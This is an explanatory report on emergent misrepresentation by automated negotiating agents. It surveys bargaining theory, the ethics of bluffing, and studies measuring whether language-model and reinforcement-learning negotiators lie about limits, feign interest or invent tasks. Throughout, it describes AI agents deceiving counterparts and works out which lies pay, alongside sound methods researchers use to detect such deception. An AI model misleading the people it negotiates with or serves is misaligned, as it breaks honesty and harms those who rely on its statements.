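# Emergent misrepresentation in automated negotiation

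## What automated negotiators do and what counts as misrepresentation

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which at least one party is a computer program that makes and answers offers itself. The program, usually called an agent, may act for a shop, a shopper or a firm that buys parts. In most research it acts for nobody and bargains over invented goods for points. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the field's aim as designing agents that exchange proposals until they reach an agreement all sides can accept, often with incomplete information and little time. Researchers have built these agents since the late 1980s. Some of the agents showed emergent misrepresentation, meaning that they misled the other side about what they wanted or would accept although nobody had designed them to.

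### A sale and a division

The simplest negotiation is a sale in which only the price is undecided. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00 and so will pay no more than that; the seller can sell it there for $1.00 and so will take no less. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $1.00 gap is the surplus, the total gain from the deal, and the price determines how they split it. At $1.50 each side gains 50 cents, while at $1.80 the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20.

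Normally neither side knows the other's limit. Economists use the term private values for what each outcome is worth to a party when only that party knows it. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a 2021 essay on bargaining chatbots, explains why simply announcing the limits would not help much. A seller who learned that the buyer would pay up to $2.00 would insist on $2.00, a buyer who learned that the seller would accept $1.00 would insist on $1.00, and the talks would stall. So the parties reveal their limits gradually, mostly through offers. A seller who receives a bid of $1.30 learns that the buyer would pay at least that much, but not how much more.

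Dividing several items is more complex because the parties may value them differently. Suppose two flatmates part ways and let their agents divide a desk, a lamp and a bicycle. Ann values the desk at 7 points, the lamp at 3 and the bicycle at 0, while Ben values them at 2, 4 and 4. The total is highest if Ann gets the desk (7 points) and Ben gets the lamp and the bicycle (8 points). But neither agent can see the other's numbers, so Ann's agent could demand the bicycle, hold out for a while, and then give it up in return for both the desk and the lamp. Ann would end with 10 points and Ben with 4. This tactic of asking for something one does not value in order to give it up later as an apparent concession is called feigned interest.

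Two-party negotiations usually follow the alternating offers protocol, in which the parties take turns to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away. In the rice sale, the seller might ask $1.90, the buyer offer $1.20, the seller come down to $1.60, and the buyer accept. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) lists those three moves as the only ones the protocol allows. The agents can't talk, so each must infer what it can about the other side from the offers. Many agents keep a running estimate of the other side, called an opponent model. Ann's feint distorts this kind of estimate through offers alone.

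Agents that use language can send messages as well as offers. A seller's message "I can't go below $1.70" is cheap talk, because sending it doesn't itself reduce the seller's payoff, it binds nobody, and the buyer cannot check it. By contrast, the buyer can accept an offer of $1.70 and hold the seller to it.

### A scale of conduct

Bargainers mislead one another in more and less blatant ways. Roughly from the mildest to the gravest, and with the same two examples, an agent may do the following:

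- stay silent, so that the rice seller never mentions a limit of $1.00;
- open with an extreme offer, such as $2.90 for the rice;
- say something true but misleading, for instance that a customer paid $1.95 last week, leaving out that the bag was twice the size;
- feign interest, as Ann's agent does with the bicycle;
- state a false fact or a false limit ("another buyer has offered me $1.80", "I can't go below $1.70");
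- make a promise it will not keep, such as a discount on the next order.

To fit all the evidence on automated bargaining, this report defines misrepresentation as a message or offer that leads the other side to a false belief about the facts or about the negotiator's values, limits or intentions. Silence alone doesn't count, and an extreme opening offer usually doesn't either, as long as both sides recognize it as an opening position. The last four kinds of conduct can all count as misrepresentation.

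The philosopher Charles Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), counts an assertion as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it to deceive and disadvantage someone. He calls true statements that create a false impression "paltering", and grants that they can do as much damage as lies. By his definition Ann's agent has not lied, because demanding a bicycle is not an assertion. That definition seems too narrow for agents that can communicate only by making offers.

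Researchers have used numerical scales to measure such distinctions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that rates transcripts, to score an agent's claims about its own limit from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement 1, and withholding information without lying 2, the neutral point. An agent that is open while still pursuing its own interest scores 3, and one that helps the other side even to its own disadvantage scores 4. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, instead asked people which tactics they would authorise, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Among 741 Americans, tough bargaining, such as an inflated opening demand, averaged 5.2, withholding information 5.1, and misrepresentation 3.7, a little below the middle of the scale. Respondents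 were therefore more willing to authorise hiding a bottom line than misstating their interests, but on average they did not firmly reject misstating them.

### Does an expected bluff deceive anyone?

It is hard to say whether a negotiator who misstates their limit is lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a house seller who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price they will accept, but who would take $80,000. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) concedes that this is a lie under standard definitions. He argues that those definitions are wrong, and that such statements would rarely be lies in a society where people commonly misstate their bargaining positions. He also thinks the bluff is usually permissible, but only for someone with good reason to believe that the other party is bluffing too.

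*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* applies a similar idea to chatbots. In one example, a used-car dealer says that no buyer could get the car for less than $25,000 in the area and offers it at $24,500, while the customer claims a budget of $20,000. Both claims are false, but neither party takes the other's at face value. In a second example, the dealer falsely says that a mechanic has recently certified the airbags. The essay distinguishes the two cases by trust, because convention invites the customer to rely on what a dealer says about safety but not on what the dealer says about the lowest price. It supports this with an economic model in which a firm's chatbot exaggerates until the harm from exaggerating a little more, to the firm's reputation for example, would equal the gain. Buyers who know how much exaggeration to expect subtract it, so it neither informs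 nor misleads them.

American legal ethics rules make a similar distinction. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as material facts, according to the official comment quoted in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training publisher PLI. In the version of the rule that Washington Courts publish, a partly true but misleading statement about a material fact can amount to misrepresentation, even though a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts.

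Sherwood rejects the whole exemption. He argues that if everyone had agreed that claims about limits may be false, such claims would carry no meaning and nobody would make them; bargainers make them because they hope to be believed. He also illustrates how hard it is to lie only about limits. A salesman, Zach, wants to avoid giving a discount that his boss would happily grant. He tells the customer that the boss forbids discounts, then also lies about a plain fact by saying that other customers are interested. Alan Strudler defends false claims about limits as a risk that bargainers knowingly run and as a useful signal. *An unreasonable assumption* (Sherwood, 2025), a later reply to Strudler, disputes both defences.

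The evidence on human bargainers does not fully support the defenders' case. Sherwood cites a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 business students, playing a truck manufacturer, knew that the part under negotiation would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract would last, 55 per cent lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. Those who lied did so about a fact, which the supposed exemption clearly does not cover. *Bluffs, Lies, and Consequences*, a study of buyers and suppliers, does find that people treat bluffs more leniently than lies. Targets of a bluff stayed willing to negotiate with the bluffer, while targets of a lie mostly did not. But the targets of bluffs were also angry with themselves, which suggests that the bluffs had fooled them.

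Whether a false limit misleads depends on the listener, and the case for tolerating one is weakest when the speaker is a machine. The chatbot essay acknowledges that people may trust a bot on any subject, including price, and that convention in Scandinavia may call for disclosure from the start. It also describes an honest dealer who gives a true minimum of $32,000. The customer assumes this is a bluff, offers $26,000 and leaves. The essay concludes that a bot that never lies can do worse for both sides, but one could equally blame the habit of bluffing, which leads customers to disbelieve true statements. Researchers can address this by recording what the agent said separately from how the other side interpreted it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues do this by scoring the listener's credulity as well as the speaker's honesty.

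### When misrepresentation is emergent

Sometimes the programmer designs a false limit into the agent, by writing a rule such as "first demand an item you do not want". Sometimes the operator instructs the agent to state one, nowadays usually in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it starts work. Misrepresentation is emergent only if nobody programmed, instructed or specifically rewarded the agent to mislead. It still counts as emergent if the agent earns points for profit and gains from a lie that the other side believes, just as it gains from patience or a clever counteroffer, but not if the agent earns points for fooling its partner.

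A study of emergent misrepresentation must show that the agent had the truth available, as well as that it said something false without being told to, since language models often produce falsehoods by mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) builds this check into KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents. Before each conversation, with no customer present and no business incentive, the model answers a neutral question, such as whether a certain customer is entitled to a refund to the original means of payment. Only cases it answers correctly count towards its score for lying. The model then talks to the customer under different prompts. One gives it a private business objective that favours refusal, but no instruction to deceive; another explicitly tells it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. An honest control,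 without the conflict of interest, measures how many false claims occur anyway. Refusal is correct in 48 of the 112 cases, so that a truthful "no" is not mistaken for a lie. The check covers the entitlement but not the fees or deadlines an agent might invent, and for those only the honest control helps. In a price negotiation, the agent's prompt normally states its own limit, which makes part of the check easy.

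The comparison with other incentives is the requirement that studies most easily skip. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a toy case to show why it is needed. A program tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a cover-up, but the coin toss that produced the denial did not depend on whether denial pays. Shkolnikov proposes checking for falsehoods in both directions. A model that is merely unreliable should sometimes deny trades it made and sometimes confess to trades it never made, although only the denials protect its gains. In the rice sale, a buyer with a limit of $2.00 may falsely claim a limit of $1.60 or $2.40, but only the lower claim helps it. If the false claims are mostly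 on the profitable side, and become less common when the agent no longer profits from them, the incentive is probably causing them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes the historical case for such controls. Researchers in the 1970s believed that they had taught apes sign language, largely because of striking anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. A single transcript of a scheming salesbot is about as weak as evidence as one of those anecdotes. The paper also separates capability from propensity. If a model deceives when told to, that shows it can deceive, but not how often it would do so without being told.

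Shkolnikov would not call a strategy "emergent" if the model could have picked it up from its training data, much as one would not credit a misleading script to the person who reads it aloud. That is a fair restriction if the question is whether a machine invented deceit by itself. It is stricter than the definition used here, under which behaviour is emergent if nobody set out to produce it. Few language models could meet Shkolnikov's standard, because they have learned from a great deal of human haggling.

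### How agents learn, and the generations so far

An automated negotiator can learn to misrepresent through either of two kinds of training. Imitation training makes a model more likely to give the reply that a person gave at the same point in a recorded conversation. If the people bluffed, the model learns to bluff, whether or not bluffing worked. In reinforcement learning, the agent bargains and receives a score, and behaviour that earned a higher score becomes more likely. The agent can therefore learn to bluff because bluffing works, even if no example contained it. Developers often apply the two in turn, which makes it harder to tell where a behaviour came from. When agents that divided items in a 2017 experiment feigned interest, their developers attributed it to the pursuit of the goal, whereas *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* lists the same behaviour among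 the things that agents learn from human negotiators.

Programmers wrote the early agents' strategies by hand, and *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) still cites the decision functions that Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings published in 1998. By 2012 a competition between automated negotiators had reached its third edition (see "Tournaments between hand-written agents"). Agents that bargained in English sentences followed in 2017 (see "Dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning"). Work also continued on agents that exchange only offers, and in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) such agents learn their strategies through training. In the newest generation, a general-purpose language model writes both the offer and the accompanying message. Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Opus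 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a role, a limit and the rules, and also used models with further training for profit.

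## Why private information makes misrepresentation pay: the theory of bargaining

Before programs did much bargaining, economists had worked out why a bargainer gains by misstating its limit. A buyer who seems less keen pays less, and a seller who seems more reluctant is paid more. This explanation requires neither malice nor language. The risk of losing the deal restricts how far either side exaggerates.

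### A sale with sealed offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a sale in which the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the good's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller (their reservation prices) are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each side knows its own reservation price but only the range of the other's.

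A buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a seller who honestly asks for its cost. If the buyer raises its bid by 0.01, it also trades with sellers whose costs lie between the old bid and the new one, and gains its value minus its bid from each of them. But it pays 0.005 more in every deal it would have made anyway. At a bid of 0.8 the extra deals bring no gain, so the buyer does better to bid less. The gain and the loss balance when value minus bid equals half the bid, which happens at two thirds of the value, or 0.53. Shading the bid from 0.8 to 0.53 raises the buyer's expected gain from 0.16 to 0.21.

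The seller can reason likewise and ask for more than its cost, and the buyer then has to respond to inflated asks. The adjustments come to rest in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side gains by changing its own alone. This game has an equilibrium in which both strategies are straight lines:

- the buyer bids 2/3 of its value plus 1/12;
- the seller asks 2/3 of its cost plus 1/4.

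We can check the buyer's formula using the earlier balance. The lowest ask is now 1/4 instead of 0, so value minus bid must equal half of the bid's distance above 1/4, and solving for the bid gives the formula. Together, the buyer's and seller's formulas imply that the bid reaches the ask only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

If the value is 0.8 and the cost 0.4, the buyer bids 0.617, the seller asks 0.517, and they trade at 0.567. Honest offers would have produced a price of 0.6, so the exaggerations largely cancel out. If the value is 0.6 and the cost 0.4, the buyer bids 0.483, the seller again asks 0.517, and they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

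Averaged over all values and costs, including the pairings in which no trade is worthwhile, the expected gains are as follows.

| Conduct | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total | Share of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both offer their true limits | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Seller honest, buyer bids 2/3 of its value | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Both follow the linear equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

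The total in the last row can be checked by hand. A gap of size d between value and cost has a density of 1 − d, so integrating d × (1 − d) from 0 to 1 gives the possible gains, 1/6. The two sides trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, and integrating from there gives 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

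So both sides would be better off if both were honest, but neither can bring this about by being honest alone. If the seller follows its equilibrium strategy, the buyer with a value of 0.8 expects to gain 0.15 by shading its bid and only 0.11 by bidding its true value.

Nobody in this equilibrium is fooled, because a seller who knows the buyer's formula can work back from a bid of 0.617 to a value of 0.8. The harm comes from lost deals. Shading becomes misrepresentation only when the other side treats the bid as the bidder's true value, as a negotiator would if its opponent model assumed honest offers.

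### Why honesty has to be paid for

Changing the rules can remove the incentive to misrepresent. Economists call rules incentive compatible if no party can gain by reporting its values falsely when the other party reports honestly. The midpoint rule does not meet this condition, but a rule that the good changes hands at a fixed price of 0.5, and only if both sides agree, does. Neither side's report can move the price, so a party that lies can only miss a trade it would gain from or make one at a loss. However, the fixed price also prevents trade between a buyer at 0.8 and a seller at 0.6, and in this example it captures only 75% of the possible gains, less than mutual exaggeration does. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a suitably chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible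 gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that cleverer rules cannot escape the problem either. Their theorem assumes that:

- one seller has a single indivisible good and faces one buyer, and both care only about expected profit, not risk;
- the value and the cost are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within its own interval;
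- the two intervals overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile;
- either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no incentive compatible rules lead to trade in exactly those cases where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

Suppose a broker tries to make honesty attractive by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party can improve its price by lying, because its price depends only on what the other reports. (Second-price auctions rely on a similar device; see "Bargaining rules designed to make lying useless".) But if the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.8. Each gains 0.4 from a deal that creates a surplus of only 0.4, so the broker must supply the other 0.4. On average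 the broker loses 1/6 per pairing, which equals the average surplus from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme with the same properties needs a smaller subsidy, so without that money some worthwhile deals must fail.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, through an argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a broker could ask both sides for their true values in confidence and then make the moves that each would have made. Anyone who gained by lying to this broker would also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, which is impossible in equilibrium. For the sealed-offer game, the broker would approve a sale only if the reported gap was at least 1/4, at a price of one third of (value + cost + 0.5). Both sides could then tell the truth, and they would still trade at 0.567 in the first case above and fail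 to trade in the second.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the buyer's and seller's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voluntary bargaining game without outside money can achieve an average gain from trade of at most 9/64 in equilibrium, however many rounds or messages it allows.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions and fails if, for example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade then happens and nobody has a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money and the good contribute separately to a party's welfare. They found that trade can be fully efficient if what people privately know doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

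An experiment can easily fail to meet the overlap condition. In the rice negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues set for language models, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. At a fixed price of $2.10, every deal would have gone through without anyone lying. Agents could still gain a larger share of the surplus by lying, but the theorem does not imply that any deals had to be lost.

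A more basic limit is that the theorem applies only to parties who will lie whenever they gain from it. Two agents that report truthfully for some other reason, for instance because their developers built them that way, would capture the full 1/6 under the plain midpoint rule. But an honest agent facing a dishonest one would end up in the seller's position in the second row of the table.

### How much cheap talk can convey

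Unlike a sealed offer, cheap talk does not commit the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that it can still carry some information between self-interested agents, and that how much depends on how far apart their interests are.

Suppose a shop's agent knows what size of freezer suits a customer, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all sizes equally likely. The customer wants that size, but the shop wants to sell one that is larger by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the size bought and the size it wants. With a bias of 0.1, exact advice is not stable. If the customer believed the agent, the agent would recommend 0.6 to someone who needed 0.5. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the agent would then have to add more.

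Vague advice can still be truthful, because it leaves the agent no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the agent says "small" for needs below 0.3 and "large" for the rest. The customer then buys the average size in the category, 0.15 or 0.65. When the customer needs exactly 0.3, the shop would like to sell 0.4, midway between the two, so its agent has no preference. For any other need, the agent does better by naming the true category.

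Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the informed side reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the maximum number of intervals for this example as the largest whole number N for which 2 × bias × N × (N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the messages convey no information.

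Even these numbers are upper bounds, because there is always another equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the messages are meaningless and the listener ignores them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* applies the point to training, where two agents that end up with a useless channel may have converged, but to the wrong equilibrium.

In a dispute purely about price, the two sides' interests are almost completely opposed. Every seller wants the buyer to think its cost is high, whatever the cost actually is, so the claim shouldn't persuade anyone. In a real sale, the two sides share a small interest in reaching a deal, because a seller who overstates its limit may lose the buyer. They share more when several items are at stake, since both gain if each gets what it values most. As in the sealed-offer game, though, nobody in these equilibria holds a systematically false belief. The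 theory predicts vagueness and distrust when everyone understands the incentives, and deception can succeed only if the listener has misjudged them.

### Feigned interest in a division of goods

The overview of the Automated Negotiation League (2026), a competition for negotiating programs, gives an example of feigned interest. Anna and Bart share a basket of cherries, apples and bananas. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's preferences are the reverse. Anna knows his preferences and pretends to love bananas.

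The example has no numbers, so suppose Anna values all the cherries at 5, the apples at 3 and the bananas at 2. Bart values the bananas at 5, the apples at 3 and the cherries at 2. They can divide each fruit in any proportion, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the division with the highest product of their reported gains. Two agents that model each other and look for a fair compromise could reach roughly the same division without a referee.

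If both are honest, Anna gets the cherries, Bart gets the bananas, and they halve the apples. Each gains 6.5. Now suppose Anna reports Bart's values as her own. The two reports are identical, so the rule requires only that each side receive 5 reported points, and many divisions do that. One gives Anna the cherries and the apples, which are truly worth 8 to her. Another gives her the bananas, worth 2. If one of these two is chosen at random and she gets the better one with probability p, she expects 8p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds the honest 6.5 only when p is above 0.75. With an even chance she expects 5, which is less than she would get by telling the truth.

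Anna can avoid most of this risk by copying Bart less exactly.

| Anna's report (cherries, apples, bananas) | Anna's true gain | Bart's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 5, 3, 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Exact copy: 2, 3, 5, good outcome | 8 | 5 |
| Exact copy: 2, 3, 5, bad outcome | 2 | 5 |
| Near copy: 2.1, 3, 4.9 | 7.95 | 5.05 |

In the last row, the reports differ just enough for the rule to assign Anna all the cherries and about 98% of the apples. She gains almost as much as in the best case, without the risk of losing a tie. Anna and Bart together gain 13, as they did when both were honest, so this lie only moves points from Bart to Anna.

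The near copy works only because Anna knows what Bart wants. If he preferred cherries as she does, the same report would leave her with the bananas and about half of the apples, a gain of 3.55 instead of the 5 she would have got by being honest. *Lying in negotiations*, a short essay on bargaining rules, argues more generally that a liar who knows an honest partner's values can choose any outcome that the rule would produce for some possible set of reports, by submitting the right report. The essay adds that it is unclear how far this holds when both sides' values are hidden, and that repeated dealings allow some reprisal. Better opponent modelling can therefore help an agent find efficient trades, but it also lets the agent work out which false preference to display, which its designers may not intend.

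Bart can lie too, and Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) treats both sides' reports as moves in a game. It finds that mutual lying need not produce a bad division. Certain divisions that a market would produce if both sides started with equal budgets are also equilibria of the lying game. In the fruit example, Anna and Bart could each claim to value cherries and bananas at 5 and apples at 3, each overstating their interest in the fruit they like least. If they settle the resulting tie by halving the apples as before, each gains 6.5 and neither can do better with a different report.

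But that is only one of several equilibria. In another, Bart reports honestly, Anna copies his report exactly, and the tie is broken in her favor. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, also notes that when preferences are private, no single report is best against every report the other side might make. Some manipulated outcomes even leave both sides worse off than another division would have. In theory, then, a negotiator can gain by feigning interest, but the theory doesn't establish how often this happens or how much the partner loses.

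### Whether a learning agent finds these strategies

The existence of an equilibrium doesn't tell us whether agents that start elsewhere will reach it, or which one they will reach if there are many. Bichler, Kohring and colleagues (2022), in *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*, tested this on the sealed-offer sale with two algorithms that gradually adjust both sides' bidding towards a higher expected gain. One of them, which used neural networks, reliably reached the linear equilibrium. The other also found equilibria in which bids jump between a few fixed levels. Neither algorithm's objective included concealment, so a reward for profit was enough to produce shading.

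This result is useful but narrow, because Bichler and colleagues built the algorithms to find equilibria in a game whose range of values was known. Even then, they could prove convergence only for linear bidding strategies that started close to the solution. People also tend toward equilibrium, with much less calculation. In *Reinforcement-Based Adaptive Learning in Asymmetric Two-Person Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Rapoport, Daniel and Seale (1998) had participants bargain with the same partner for 50 rounds, with one side better informed. The participants' offers broadly followed the linear equilibrium.

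In cheap talk, a sender that learns departs from the classical prediction. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaced the informed side of Crawford and Sobel's model with a simple reinforcement learner. The learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from sending each message for each fact, and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The listener always knows the learner's current habits and responds as well as possible. When interests diverge, the interval equilibria are unstable. In simulations, the learner used a single message for all facts above some threshold. Below it, the learner kept drifting towards the message for the next higher fact. Once the listener adjusted, the exaggeration stopped working and the learner inflated its messages again. This cycle conveyed more information than the best classical equilibrium and left both sides better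 off. The result depends on the listener keeping up, and one who adjusted more slowly would presumably be misled in the meantime.

Calvano and colleagues also found exaggeration when the two sides' interests fully coincided. A reinforcement learner must sometimes try random messages, so a sensible listener discounts what it hears, and the learner then overstates to make up for the discount. Across 1,000 simulated runs, the learner never settled on complete honesty, although the two sides always obtained at least 98% of the possible gains. A trained agent may therefore inflate its claims without any conflict of interest, which is one more reason to compare its behaviour under different incentives.

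Language models are even less like the theorists' bargainers, because they have habits learned from human text. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a multi-round version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game (see "Language models optimised for profit"), models that knew both sides' limits misled partners who knew only their own, but still got less than half of the surplus.

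## Bargaining rules designed to make lying useless

Between 1989 and 1996 the computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein looked for bargaining rules under which a program would gain nothing by misrepresenting itself. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996), they imagine representatives of several companies meeting to choose the rules by which their programs will negotiate. No company can force another to build an honest program, but together they can choose rules that remove the incentive to build a dishonest one. In this work a programmer plans the lies in advance, so they are not emergent. But a rule that makes a lie unprofitable does so whether the lie came from a programmer or a training process.

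### Paying the second-lowest bid

The two researchers often introduced the idea with the example of a long-distance telephone call. When a customer dials, the telephone requests a per-minute price from three carriers' computers and picks the lowest. Suppose MCI could carry the call at an acceptable profit for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23.

If the winner receives what it bid, MCI has a reason to bid more than 18 cents. It might bid 21, guessing that no rival will go below 22. It would then lose the call to AT&T, although it was the cheapest carrier. All three companies would also spend money guessing one another's costs, for instance by finding out which of a rival's switching stations were down.

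Now suppose the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. MCI bids its true minimum of 18 cents and receives AT&T's bid of 20. Bidding higher could lose MCI the call but could not raise its payment, which depends only on AT&T's bid. Bidding lower changes the outcome only if a rival has bid less than 18, and then MCI would carry the call at a loss. So each carrier does best to bid its true minimum, whatever the others do. Economists call this a second-price or Vickrey auction.

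The caller pays an extra two cents a minute for honesty here, and less if many carriers compete. Two agents who bargain only with each other have no caller to pay for honesty, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that this is a serious problem in an ordinary sale. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore turned to negotiations in which cooperation never does harm, so neither agent has to wonder whether a deal is worthwhile.

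### Postmen who exchange letters

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes two postmen who each collect a bag of letters, deliver them on foot and return to the post office. The letters weigh nothing, and only walking takes effort. Before they leave, the postmen can swap letters so that they don't both walk down the same street.

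This is an example of a task-oriented domain. Each agent has a list of tasks it could do alone. The effort a set of tasks takes is the same for every agent, and every agent knows it. The agents don't get in each other's way, and they negotiate only about who does what. An agent's gain from a deal is the effort of doing its own tasks alone minus the effort of the tasks it takes on. If the talks fail, each agent delivers its own letters and gains nothing.

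Neither postman can see into the other's bag, so both announce their letters at the same time before they bargain. They then settle on the deal with the highest product of announced gains, which is the Nash rule from the fruit example, and toss a coin if two deals tie. They can reach that deal in various ways. For example, both agents may propose a deal at each step, with neither allowed to demand more than before and the talks collapsing if neither concedes. Since any such procedure leads to the same result, lying can help an agent only during the announcement.

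The rules also determine which deals the agents may consider:

- a pure deal is a fixed division of the tasks;
- a mixed deal is a division plus a lottery over which agent gets which share;
- an all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one agent does everything and the other does nothing.

Under all-or-nothing deals the agents bargain only over the odds. The Nash rule gives both the same expected gain, which means that the first agent does all the work with probability

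p = 1/2 + (c1 − c2) / 2c,

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two announced lists and c is the cost of doing everything on both. The agent with the longer round is more likely to end up with the whole job. A liar wants to lower its own p without creating more work for itself than it saves.

### A hidden letter, a phantom and a decoy

In the 1989 paper's first example, eight places lie on a ring road, each one unit from the next, and one of them is the post office. Postman A has a letter for the place next to the post office and another for a place three units away in the other direction. Postman B has one letter, for the place directly opposite the post office. Each would walk 8 units alone, but a single trip round the ring would serve all three addresses. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes that trip, and each expects to save 4 units of walking.

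If A hides the letter for next door, it seems to need a walk of only 6 units, so it can refuse any deal that sends it round the ring. With pure deals, the only acceptable outcome is that B delivers all the announced letters. A secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking 2 units and gaining 6. B walks 8 units, as it would have alone, and gains nothing.

With all-or-nothing deals, the same lie fails. Under the formula, lying lowers A's chance of walking the ring from 1/2 to 3/8, but in the other 5/8 of cases A still has to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 4.25 units, compared with 4 if it had been honest.

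A phantom letter is one that does not exist. Suppose postmen A and B both have letters for the same two houses, one a unit from the post office and the other two units away on the opposite side. Each would walk 6 units to deliver its own letters alone. The sensible pure deal sends one postman to each house, which saves 4 units for the one with the shorter trip and 2 for the other. If a coin toss decides who goes where, each expects to save 3. Now suppose A claims to have another letter, for a house three units beyond the nearer one. B would have to walk 8 units to deliver it, more than it would walk without a deal, so the deal assigns that side to A. A walks only to the nearer house and back, and saves 4 units for certain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this lie safe because B cannot check whether anyone delivered the letter.

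Under all-or-nothing deals, inventing an extra letter makes A worse off even if nobody notices the lie. Its chance of doing the whole round rises to 3/4, and its expected gain falls from 3 to 1.5. In the remaining quarter of cases, B has to deliver everything and asks A for the letter to the distant house, which A cannot produce. The 1989 paper assumes an infinite penalty for a discovered lie, so any chance of discovery deters lying. A large enough finite penalty would also work.

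That threat doesn't deter a decoy, a false task that the liar can produce on demand. If B asks for the letter, A can write a note to the householder and hand it over. In the 1996 article's example, A's real round costs 6, B's costs 4, and a joint round costs 7. If both are honest, A does the joint round with probability 9/14 and each gains 1.5. Now suppose A invents a letter for a house it would pass on its way home. Its own round still seems to cost 6, but the joint round seems to cost 9, because the best route for all the real letters doesn't pass that house. The difference between the two postmen's costs is still 2, but the formula divides it by a larger number, so A's probability drops to 11/18. If A has to do the joint round, it skips the decoy, so its expected gain rises to 1.72. B walks 9 units instead of 7 when it does the round, and its expected gain falls to 0.5.

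A needs to know much less than Anna, who had to know Bart's tastes to feign interest in bananas successfully. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that under all-or-nothing deals, an agent that knows only that its own round is the longer one may gain, and never loses, by inventing tasks that lie on its way.

### Which lies pay under which rules

Whether a lie works depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of task-oriented domain, each contained in the one before.

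A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen example satisfies this condition because one postman can always walk the two rounds one after the other.

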